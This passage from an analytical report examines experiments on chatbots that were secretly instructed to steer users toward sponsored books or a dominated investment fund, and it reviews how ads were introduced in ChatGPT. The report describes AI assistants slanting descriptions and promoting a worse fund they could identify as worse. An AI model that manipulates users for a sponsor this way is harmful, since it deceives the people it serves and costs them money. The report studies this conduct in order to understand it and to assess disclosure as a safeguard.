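| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | 24 people | 3 people |

In the three persuasion groups, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Most people had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up, so the drop was larger as a share of those who had kept one. In the unlabelled persuasion group, 26 of the 152 people who had kept their book gave it up, or about one in six.

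The researchers see the larger drop among chatbot users as a sign that trust in a chatbot may be unusually fragile once people learn of its commercial aim. A simpler explanation is that many more people in the persuasion groups had chosen a sponsored book, and people whose book wasn't sponsored had little reason to change their minds.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. It assumes that people who kept their book were as likely to have a sponsored one as the rest of their group, and that only people with sponsored books gave them up. In the persuasion group, about 93 of the 152 keepers would then have had a sponsored book, and 26 of those 93 (28%) gave it up. In the search group, 10 of about 30 (33%) would have done so. On these assumptions, search users were at least as put off by the news as chatbot users, though the numbers are too small to be sure. Comparing only people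 who had chosen sponsored books would be a fairer test.

The labelled group's reaction is harder to explain, because nearly as many of them gave up their book even though they had known about the promotion from the start. The researchers suggest that they learned more from the debriefing than from the label, because the debriefing described the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. Some may have understood only then that the chatbot had slanted its descriptions, while others may just have disliked the word "manipulation".

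### What keeping the book says about harm

Before the debriefing, people in the persuasion groups kept their book at least as often as those in the other groups. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbots must have created "genuine conviction", because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the dollar.

That seems right, but a person can be convinced and still be worse off. Nobody had read the book yet, so they were judging it by a description the chatbot had written to sell it. Their willingness to keep it shows that they believed the description, not that it was accurate.

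The dollar was also a crude measure. About two thirds of participants preferred it to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash when the researchers offered $2. Most people evidently didn't care much about their book, which probably made them easier to steer. The choice also can't detect smaller losses. Someone who was steered from a book worth $6 to them to one worth $3 would keep the book either way. (The researchers later found that they couldn't deliver the e-books, so they paid each person who had kept one its retail price. Those who had taken the dollar would have done better to keep the book.)

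More importantly, serious harm was unlikely because sponsors were chosen at random, so the chatbot usually steered people from one well-reviewed, relevant book to another. Real advertisers may pay to promote overpriced or unsuitable products, and chatbots may recommend them. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) report that in an earlier study by Wu and colleagues, most leading models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when their instructions mildly hinted at sponsorship. Wu and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show how many travellers would have bought the expensive ticket.

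A chatbot could also do harm through the questions it asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), AI models shopped for simulated users in 40 cases. Asking a question designed to favour the sponsored product increased the cases in which the model chose that product from 16 to 28, and all 12 changes left the simulated user with a worse product. A real shopper might have resisted, or might have thought the chatbot was being thorough.

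Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their participants weren't weighing costs as they would with their own money, that they tested only e-books, and that each person shopped only once. People may be harder to sway when buying a laptop. Over many purchases, they might come to trust a chatbot more, or notice that it is promoting products and ignore it. The researchers also note that real advertisers would match products to users, which could make persuasion stronger than it was with randomly assigned sponsorship. One of them, Horta Ribeiro, had a research grant from eBay for work on ethical shopping agents, but the team used none of the money for this experiment and eBay had no role in it.

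Nobody appears to have published a replication yet. The most useful replication would run the labelled and unlabelled versions at the same time and add a search page with the same persuasive descriptions.

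## Investment advice from a chatbot with a disclosed interest

In April and May 2026, Greubel and colleagues asked 2,300 people on Prolific to choose between two virtual index funds, which follow a whole market instead of picking shares. One fund was certain to pay out less than the other, so the researchers could measure the harm of a wrong choice. Harm is harder to measure when a chatbot steers a shopper from one well-reviewed novel to another, because the shopper may lose nothing.

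### Why one fund is always worse

Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, with 400 units worth £1. They first decided how much to put into a fictitious share index every period, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each period, the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. Investors learned the two funds' exact fees only after fixing the amount:

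| | Fee on each purchase | Fee on the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 2 units | 9% |
| Fund B | 6 units | 3% |

Someone who invests all 100 units has this much left after both fees, before any growth:

Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18

Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

Both funds follow the same index, so its movements change both amounts by the same percentage. Fund B therefore pays out about 2% more whether the index rises or falls, and economists say it dominates Fund A. But on an investment of only 45 units, Fund A leaves 39.13 and Fund B 37.83, so Fund A dominates. The two funds pay out the same on an investment of about 66.7 units.

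A reader may simply prefer the novel that a chatbot promotes, but a dominated fund is the worse choice whatever an investor's taste for risk. Anyone the chatbot persuaded to choose it therefore lost money.

However, given the index's average growth, the wrong fund cost an investor less than 9 pence on average, whatever amount they had chosen. Some people may have sensed that little was at stake and taken the advice to avoid doing the arithmetic. By comparison, a 2% difference on a £100,000 pension pot would be £2,000.

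### How advice changed people's choices

A control group of 300 investors chose without advice, and 63.7% picked the better fund. The other investors had to send at least one message to an adviser. For 1,200 of them, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had hidden instructions to steer them subtly towards one randomly chosen fund. Half of these people talked to a chatbot with no stated interest, and half to one presented as their bank's. Another 600 investors talked to an ordinary participant, and 200 to a professional financial adviser. The human advisers earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the fund they were promoting, and investors knew the bonus depended on their choice.

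The table shows the share of investors who chose the better fund:

| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 |
| Ordinary participant, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 |
| Professional adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 |

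The chatbot with no stated interest raised the rate of correct choices by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. When asked neutrally which fund was better, the same model was right in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so it could have given the right answer nearly every time.

A chatbot promoting the worse fund misled many people even when the choice was one that most people got right without advice. Among people who had invested enough for Fund B to be better, 88% of those without advice chose it, compared with 48% of those whose chatbot promoted Fund A. But many of the 88% had probably not worked out the answer, because among people who had invested less, for whom Fund A was better, 72% of those without advice also chose Fund B. Most people seem to have followed a rule of thumb, such as avoiding the higher percentage fee, and a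 chatbot could easily give them a plausible reason to abandon it.

### What investors knew about the bank's interest

In the bank version, another participant played the bank and received £2.50 if the investor chose the promoted fund. Investors read in the instructions, under the heading "Payment", that this participant would receive a bonus, "the size of which depends on your choice of fund provider". They weren't told which fund would earn the participant the bonus or how much it would be.

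Greubel and colleagues predicted that the disclosure would make investors more sceptical and the chatbot less influential, but it did not. The gap between the two kinds of promotion was 2 points larger with the bank's chatbot, and the margin of error makes it unlikely that the disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by more than about 14%. The evidence of failure is much firmer here than for the bookshop's "Sponsored" labels, where the results were consistent with a reduction of nearly a third.

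However, the researchers changed two things at once. Investors learned that the bank had an interest, but also that the chatbot came from a bank, which may have made it seem more expert. If so, the two effects could have cancelled out. A group told that the chatbot came from a bank, but not that the bank had an interest, would have separated the two effects. The researchers also ran the versions on different days, and the groups differed somewhat in age, occupation and region, although adjusting for these differences hardly changed the results.

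The questionnaire had no questions about trust or suspicion, but investors rated how much the advice had influenced them. The average was 3.39 out of 5 with both chatbots, so those who knew of the bank's interest didn't even think they had resisted the advice more. People who got bad advice were only slightly less satisfied with it. With the bank's chatbot, average satisfaction was 3.76 when it promoted the worse fund and 3.98 when it promoted the better one.

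### Chatbot and human advisers

Ordinary participants acting as advisers swayed investors toward either the better or the worse fund, but much less than the bank's chatbot did. The share of investors who chose the promoted fund was higher with the chatbot than with a human adviser, by 9.9 percentage points when it was the better fund and 13.6 points when it was the worse one.

Some of that difference comes from the humans' inexperience. Professional advisers promoting the worse fund did almost as well as the chatbots, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because each of the two professional groups had only about 100 investors.

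The transcripts suggest that the chatbots argued better. Investors usually sent only one message, whether to a chatbot or a human. The chatbots gave the funds' fees as a reason in 91% of conversations, and the humans did so in 81%. The humans used a wider range of other arguments, and in ten of their 800 conversations they even mentioned a bonus or incentive.

The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate every conversation for persuasiveness from 1 to 9, without telling it which advisers were human. Chatbots averaged 6.2 and humans 4.7. Among the conversations in this analysis, chatbots succeeded 12 percentage points more often than humans. Adjusting for the ratings reduced the difference to 2 points, but it was 6 points when the researchers also adjusted for features of the language, such as tone. Claude Haiku 4.5, from a different company, gave similar results, which matters because a model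 might favour text that it wrote itself.

This is only a correlation, and it doesn't rule out the machine heuristic. Investors knew whether they were talking to a machine, and some may have thought a chatbot was more objective than a person on commission. The experiment also had no human advisers with an undisclosed interest, so it can't show whether disclosure works better against people than against chatbots.

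### An earlier experiment with two novels

An experiment from January 2024 preceded both the fund experiment and most research on commercial steering by chatbots. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people in the United Kingdom to make a hypothetical choice between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. Participants chatted for ten minutes with a GPT-4 shopping assistant that had hidden instructions to promote one of the two.

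Participants were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a novel when the assistant promoted it than when it promoted the other one. The assistant admitted to one participant, who liked fantasy and crime novels, that they might enjoy *Kafka on the Shore*, which has talking cats. It then praised their openness to new things and recommended *Norwegian Wood* as a contrast. The participant called this "a compelling argument".

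Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the assistant had been trying to influence their choice towards a particular book, with a possible £2 bonus for a correct answer. Despite the paper's title, 61% said yes, and 96% of these people named the right book. Every assistant was promoting something, so there is no way to tell how often people would have wrongly suspected a neutral one. But people guessing at random would have named the right book only half the time, so most of those who said yes must have had some idea of what the assistant was doing, at least once the question made them think about it.

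That is far more than the 22% who reported bias in the later bookshop, probably because these participants spent ten minutes on only two books and had a reason to answer carefully. They also had a hint, because Werner and colleagues, to avoid deceiving anyone, had said in the instructions that the assistant represented a seller who would rather sell some books than others. Like the bank's disclosure, this revealed an interest but not the favoured product.

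The assistant clearly influenced even the people who correctly identified the book it was promoting, though perhaps somewhat less than it influenced the others (p = 0.09). As in the political experiments, whether people noticed was not randomly assigned.

### Why didn't disclosure help?

There are three plausible explanations for why people followed an adviser with a disclosed interest:

- They didn't take the disclosure in.
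- They took it in, but couldn't tell how far to discount the advice.
- They judged the adviser's arguments on their merits and found them good.

The first explanation could account for the whole result in the fund experiment. The disclosure was a single sentence in several pages of instructions, which investors read before deciding how much to invest. They had to answer two comprehension questions, but neither was about the bank's bonus. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, studied a similar problem on blogs, where everything else on the page can distract readers from even a short, clear disclosure.

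On the other hand, the instructions mentioned several times that the chatbot came from a bank, and most adults know that banks make money from financial products. They may not apply this knowledge to their own adviser. Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites medical research in which many people accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being affected.

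Inattention is a weaker explanation for Werner's results, because most participants could say which book the assistant was promoting. It is weaker still for an experiment on human advisers in which the disclosure was almost impossible to miss.

### Coin jars and biased advisers

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked whether people discount advice enough when they know the adviser has a conflict of interest. In their experiment with 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University, some students, the estimators, guessed the value of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers examined the jars up close and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high.

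In one group, a note in large bold type directly under the suggestion said that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. These are the averages, for jars that really held $18.16 on average:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
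| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure widened the gap between suggestion and guess by about $2.50, but the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4. Cain and colleagues conclude that people discounted the advice too little. However, the change in discounting could be due to chance, and with disclosure the average guess was within two cents of the true average. This was partly luck, because students tended to underestimate the jars and the inflated advice raised their guesses. But since the average was right and the errors were larger, some people, knowing the direction of the bias but not its size, must have discounted too little and others too much.

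Investors with the bank's chatbot had even less information, because they didn't know which fund paid the bank. They could reasonably suspect whichever fund the chatbot recommended, but the advice could still be right, since the bank might also have an interest in selling the better fund. By contrast, the partisan warnings about ChatGPT, which did reduce persuasion, identified the direction of the supposed bias.

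Knowing the direction of an adviser's bias may not be enough to correct for it either. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer, and others that it came from someone who "may have been trying" to influence them in either direction. Neither warning significantly reduced the suggestion's influence. But with so few students split among eight groups, the experiment could have missed a useful effect of the warnings.

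In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure also made the advisers exaggerate more. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined two reasons for this. Advisers may expect the listener to discount what they say, or may feel that exaggerating is acceptable once the listener has been warned. The fund experiment largely avoided this problem because GPT-5 mini had the same instruction to promote a fund with or without the disclosure. The disclosure therefore failed even without an adviser deliberately compensating for it. A company required to add a disclosure could still rewrite its chatbot's instructions to make up for lost sales.

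People may follow advice even when they distrust it. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The burden of disclosure* that disclosing an adviser's interest can lower trust in the advice but increase the pressure to follow it, because people feel obliged to satisfy that interest. This pressure seems less likely with a chatbot, although a real participant did stand to gain from the bank's chatbot. In the shopping experiment by Zac and Gal, 265 people had €15 to spend on clothing and could keep whatever they didn't spend. Those who used AI reported less trust than those who used ordinary search, but still spent more.

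### Did investors judge the arguments on their merits?

If people judge arguments on their merits, good advice should work better than bad advice, and it did. When the chatbot with no stated interest promoted the better fund, it won over about 65% of the people who would otherwise have chosen wrongly:

(87.2 − 63.7) / (100 − 63.7) ≈ 65%

When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, it misled about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen correctly (29.3 out of 63.7). The chatbots' high persuasiveness ratings also fit this explanation.

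But nearly half is a lot of people to persuade of something that arithmetic can disprove. The chatbot could truthfully say that Fund A charges a third as much per purchase as Fund B, and investors who didn't do the sum couldn't tell that this was the wrong thing to focus on. They may have judged the argument by how good it sounded. This explanation is harder to dismiss for novels, where neither choice is wrong.

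Together, the experiments support the second explanation most. The coin-jar results show that disclosure can fail even when it is prominent, and the fund results show that people don't reliably recognise a bad argument. Inattention may well have made matters worse for the bank's customers. A follow-up could separate the explanations by testing whether investors remember the disclosure, telling some of them which fund pays the bank, and showing others what each fund would leave them after fees.

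A blunter disclosure would probably work better in such an experiment, but perhaps not in a bank. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in laboratory studies that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying, and few banks would tell customers that.

Greubel and colleagues suggest checking the advice itself. If two products offer the same benefits and one always pays less, a firm shouldn't recommend the worse one unless it can document why that particular customer needs it. A computer can run this check on index funds without relying on the customer to be suspicious. The check would be of little use for novels or laptops, where one option is rarely worse for everybody.

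## What users expected and suspected when ads came to ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, but some users thought they had seen ads two months earlier. On 1 December 2025 Yuchen Jin, co-founder of an AI startup, was chatting with ChatGPT about Elon Musk's appearance on a podcast when the suggestion "Find a fitness class, Connect Peloton" popped up. Jin asked on X whether ChatGPT was "already showing ads", and the post had over 480,000 views by the time BGR published *ChatGPT Doesn't Have Ads*.

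Another user had received the same suggestion from Peloton, which sells exercise bikes and classes. According to TechSpot, Daniel McAuley of OpenAI told this user that it was not an ad because there was "no financial component". The suggestion was only to install Peloton's app, and McAuley admitted that it was confusing because it was irrelevant.

A few days later, a paying customer named de Kraker saw a prompt to shop for groceries by connecting ChatGPT to the American retailer Target. When told that this wasn't an ad either, de Kraker replied, "Don't insult your paying users." Futurism's *This Is Not an Ad Either* reports that de Kraker also pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Target, announced on 19 November, which would let customers fill a Target shopping cart from ChatGPT's recommendations.

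Nick Turley, who manages ChatGPT, wrote on 6 December that there were "no live tests for ads" and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, agreed that anything resembling an ad needs care and said "we fell short", according to Startup Daily's *Now you're hallucinating*. OpenAI turned the suggestions off and promised a setting that would let users reduce or block them.

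### What the false alarms show

If OpenAI's account is right, nobody had paid for these suggestions, and the users who called them ads were mistaken. But they had come close to noticing OpenAI's own motive. ChatGPT was promoting two companies, and OpenAI wanted people to use the outside apps it had added to ChatGPT in October.

The complaints also show that some people don't assume chatbots are commercially neutral. Jin and de Kraker both suspected advertising even though they were paying customers, who had more reason than most to expect no ads. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an early 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, mentions "rampant speculation" among users who believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's answers.

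It is impossible to say how common such suspicions were. Hundreds of thousands of people may have viewed Jin's post without agreeing with it. People who post about AI on X are not typical of ChatGPT's users, and nobody counted the users who saw the same suggestions without becoming suspicious.

The Peloton suggestion looked like an ad because it had nothing to do with the conversation. "At least match the ad to the topic next time!" Jin wrote. If Jin had been asking about exercise, the suggestion might have seemed helpful, as Coursera did to the participant who wanted a study plan. But irrelevance is a poor sign that a suggestion is paid for, because advertisers try to reach people who are interested in their products. Users who rely on it will tend to miss well-chosen ads and suspect irrelevant suggestions that aren't ads.

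The Target prompt would also have looked the same whether or not anyone had paid for it, so de Kraker had to weigh a company's denial against its known business interests. Users face the same problem with a brand name inside an answer, which doesn't even come with a separate prompt to arouse suspicion.

### What OpenAI promised

In 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). On 16 January 2026, the company announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law called this "a major shift" (*OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push*, 2026).

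The ads were for adults in the United States on the free version or on Go, which costs $8 a month. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles, including "answer independence", and promised that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that ads would always be separate and clearly labelled. It also said that ads would not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics.

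According to OpenAI's help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, advertisers can't alter or rank its answers, and by default ChatGPT can't see which ads a user gets. The model can't adjust an answer to suit an ad it can't see, so this last restriction is more reassuring than a statement of good intentions, but users have only OpenAI's word that it is in place.

Because of this separation, ChatGPT also can't give users much information about an ad unless they share it with the chatbot by choosing "Ask ChatGPT" from the ad's menu.

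### How the ads look

An ad normally appears in a box below the answer, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short text and an image. At launch, OpenAI said that it would label ads as sponsored. *Ads inside AI* (2026), by the makers of the ad blocker Adblock Plus, reports that the label was "ad" when they tried ChatGPT in August. Research on news sites suggests that both words are among the clearer labels. The label also marks the ad itself, unlike the label in Tang and colleagues' experiment, which marked the whole answer.

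OpenAI has changed several of its original limits. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* lists some of the cases in which users saw no ads at first, and the help page had dropped two of them by October:

| | February 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | More than 40 |
| Logged-out users | No ads | Ads possible |
| Image generation | No ads after ChatGPT makes an image | Testing ads while ChatGPT makes an image |
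| Influence on answers | None, according to OpenAI | None, according to OpenAI |

MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that in July OpenAI also began testing ad boxes that feature several advertisers. By the end of August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. OpenAI has not changed its promise about answers, but it has changed other early rules, so users can't assume that all of them are permanent.

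Rival companies have different ad policies. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Google can show ads within and around the AI summaries above its search results, while Anthropic promises no ads or unsolicited product placements in Claude.

Microsoft's Copilot, like ChatGPT, puts labelled ads below its answers. But the Adblock Plus testers found that Copilot introduces the ad with a sentence linking it to the user's question. The product appears in a separate box, but a user could easily mistake the introduction for advice because it comes from the same assistant that answered the question.

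### Accepting ads and trusting answers

In April 2025, well before ads came to ChatGPT, a small academic survey asked 48 people about ads in chatbots' responses (*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, 2026). Of these, 27 expected such ads within a year, and only 2 considered them acceptable. One respondent wrote that "due to our trust in AI, we often fail to notice" hidden ads. With so few participants, the share of people expecting ads could be anywhere from about 42% to 70%, but many people already seemed to think of ad-free chatbots as temporary.

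People seem more tolerant of ads in larger polls, partly because they are asked about accepting ads in exchange for free access. YouGov surveyed British adults who had used generative AI in the previous three months and reported in *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms* that two thirds were open to ads. Only 21% were open to them as long as the tool stayed free, while the other 45% said it depended on how intrusive the ads were. A further 21% preferred a paid or limited version without ads.

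None of these answers shows whether people think ads would affect what the chatbot tells them. Someone may accept ads because they are confident that the answers will stay the same, or because they never trusted the answers much. *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, by the market research company Forrester, concludes from a poll of 409 people in February 2026 that most will accept some ads, depending partly on whether they believe the answers remain unbiased. Forrester didn't weight the sample to represent the public.

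Ipsos surveyed 1,085 American adults on 27–28 January, after OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT but before it launched them. 63% agreed that ads in AI search results would make them trust those results less, and 24% disagreed. Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* reports that 27% agreed strongly and 36% somewhat.

People's tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out can't explain much of this result. When the same poll asked whether ads would simplify shopping, only 36% agreed and 52% disagreed.

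A bigger uncertainty is what respondents thought the ads would look like. In *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more*, Ipsos describes OpenAI as "putting paid placement in the ChatGPT responses", which is not what the company had announced. Respondents who pictured ads inside the answers had good reason to trust those answers less. In the same poll, nearly half of Americans had never used an AI chat program, so many were predicting their reaction to something unfamiliar.

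Zappi, a market research company that works with advertisers, came closest to asking whether ads would influence answers. In *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain*, it reports that 33% worried that AI responses would become biased toward advertisers, and 28% that ads would become hard to tell from real answers. These are worries about the future, which people can have without expecting them to come true. The other 67% were not necessarily confident that answers would stay neutral, since more people chose "too many ads" (42%) and some of them may not have gone on to select other concerns.

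### Reactions after the launch

In June 2026, after ads had arrived in ChatGPT and Copilot, the owner of Adblock Plus commissioned a survey of 150 American adults, who were told about the ads and asked, "What's your reaction to that?" They answered in their own words. The most common themes were annoyance (17%) and resignation (14%). Nine percent mentioned that the service is free, and only 7% mentioned trust in the answers.

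That 7% is about ten people, one of whom said that ads "would make the answers less clean". It is far below Ipsos' 63%, but the surveys are compatible because Ipsos asked specifically about lower trust. As in the experiments, many more people seem to express a suspicion when asked about it than when invited to comment freely. Opinions may also have changed in the months between the surveys, but nobody asked the same question before and after the launch.

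The same company commissioned a larger poll in May, in which 72% of 2,066 American adults were at least somewhat concerned about chatbots using their conversations to target ads. That question is about privacy. A user may object to an advertiser learning their holiday plans, or to OpenAI using those plans to choose an ad, without doubting ChatGPT's hotel recommendation.

### OpenAI's evidence from real users

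OpenAI reports that ads have not damaged trust. In March, an update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that users rarely dismissed ads. The marketing agency Noble Studios reports that OpenAI's David Dugan told an advertising festival in June that the share of people dismissing an ad had halved since launch. According to OpenAI, ads also hadn't measurably changed how people used the app. In August, *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) said that OpenAI's measures of trust had "remained strong" as ads spread to other countries.

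This could well be true, and it is the only evidence here from people using ChatGPT for their own purposes. But OpenAI gives no figures for trust, doesn't say what it asked, and has an obvious interest in the result. The best test would compare users who see ads with a randomly chosen group who don't. OpenAI could easily run this test, but its posts don't say whether it did. If it only tracked average trust over time, improvements to ChatGPT could have hidden a loss of trust caused by the ads.

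Users who dislike ads can also avoid them by paying for Plus, or by choosing the free plan without ads, which has a lower message limit. These users would no longer be counted in the figures, so dismissals would fall even if nobody had grown to like the ads. Dismissals would also fall if the ads became more relevant, as OpenAI says they have, or if people stopped bothering to close them.

Even complete data on how often people dismiss ads would not show whether they can tell the ads from ChatGPT's answers. Someone who doesn't dismiss an ad may have recognised and ignored it, never looked at it, or taken it for part of ChatGPT's advice. Click rates are also hard to interpret. Search Engine Journal reports that some early advertisers saw people click on their ads about 0.9% of the time, compared with an average of 6.4% on Google Search, but people who search Google for a product are often about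 to buy one.

Stable trust is equally hard to interpret. Users may have noticed the ads and believed OpenAI's promise, or they may not have thought about it. Good ratings wouldn't show that answers were neutral, because people in the e-book experiment were just as satisfied with a chatbot that steered them as with one that didn't. No independent study appears to have tested whether ChatGPT users recognise its real ads, or how they think the ads affect its answers.

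The Adblock Plus testers found one sign that OpenAI is keeping its promise. ChatGPT sometimes recommended a competitor of the brand advertised below its answer. They ran only a few sessions, so this doesn't prove that its answers are always independent of the ads. But the observation is more believable because a company that sells ad blocking has little reason to make ChatGPT's ads look harmless.

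### What a labelled ad suggests about the answer

A box marked "ad" shows users which part of the screen someone paid for and implies that nobody paid for the rest. OpenAI encouraged this inference at launch by showing its ads with a note that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Users who presume that any commercial interest would be disclosed may trust everything outside the box more now that they see disclosures regularly.

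If OpenAI keeps its promise, that user is right about payments from advertisers. As of May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* identified no publicly documented chatbot or AI search service with an open auction for placing sponsored content in the text of answers. The danger is that the habit carries over to a chatbot that does embed ads in its answers.

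The ad could also have the opposite effect and make people doubt the answer too, by reminding them that OpenAI earns money from sellers. The Ipsos result suggests that many people expect to react this way. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving people identical answers containing an embedded ad, showing half of the people a separate labelled ad as well, and asking everyone why they think the chatbot named the brand.

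Some users will probably become suspicious even if OpenAI does exactly what it says. When personalisation is on, the ad system can use ChatGPT's responses as well as the user's messages to choose an ad. If ChatGPT recommends a brand of running shoes and an ad for the same brand appears underneath, the user may conclude that the company paid for the recommendation, when in fact the system chose the ad partly because of the recommendation. The user would have no way of discovering the mistake.

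An unpaid answer also isn't necessarily neutral. OpenAI's promise covers advertisers, but the company has its own interests, such as its partnership with Target. The Schneier on Security essay adds that businesses will try to shape what AI models say about them, much as they already try to rise in search results. A business that succeeded could get its product into an answer without paying OpenAI, and no label would appear.

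Users can protect themselves a little without knowing which recommendations are paid for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short requests that a user can add when a chatbot's operator has nudged it towards a sponsored product. The most effective one, which asked for a table, cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. A table makes it harder for the chatbot to leave out a cheaper option. However, the paper tested models, not whether users would think to make the request.

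Ads may become harder to distinguish from answers. In September 2026 OpenAI began testing chatbots sponsored by businesses, which *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls Sponsored Agents. Someone who clicks on an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with one. The promise of independence applies to ChatGPT's own answers, so a shopper who has learned to distrust ad boxes but trust the chat would now be chatting with the advertiser.
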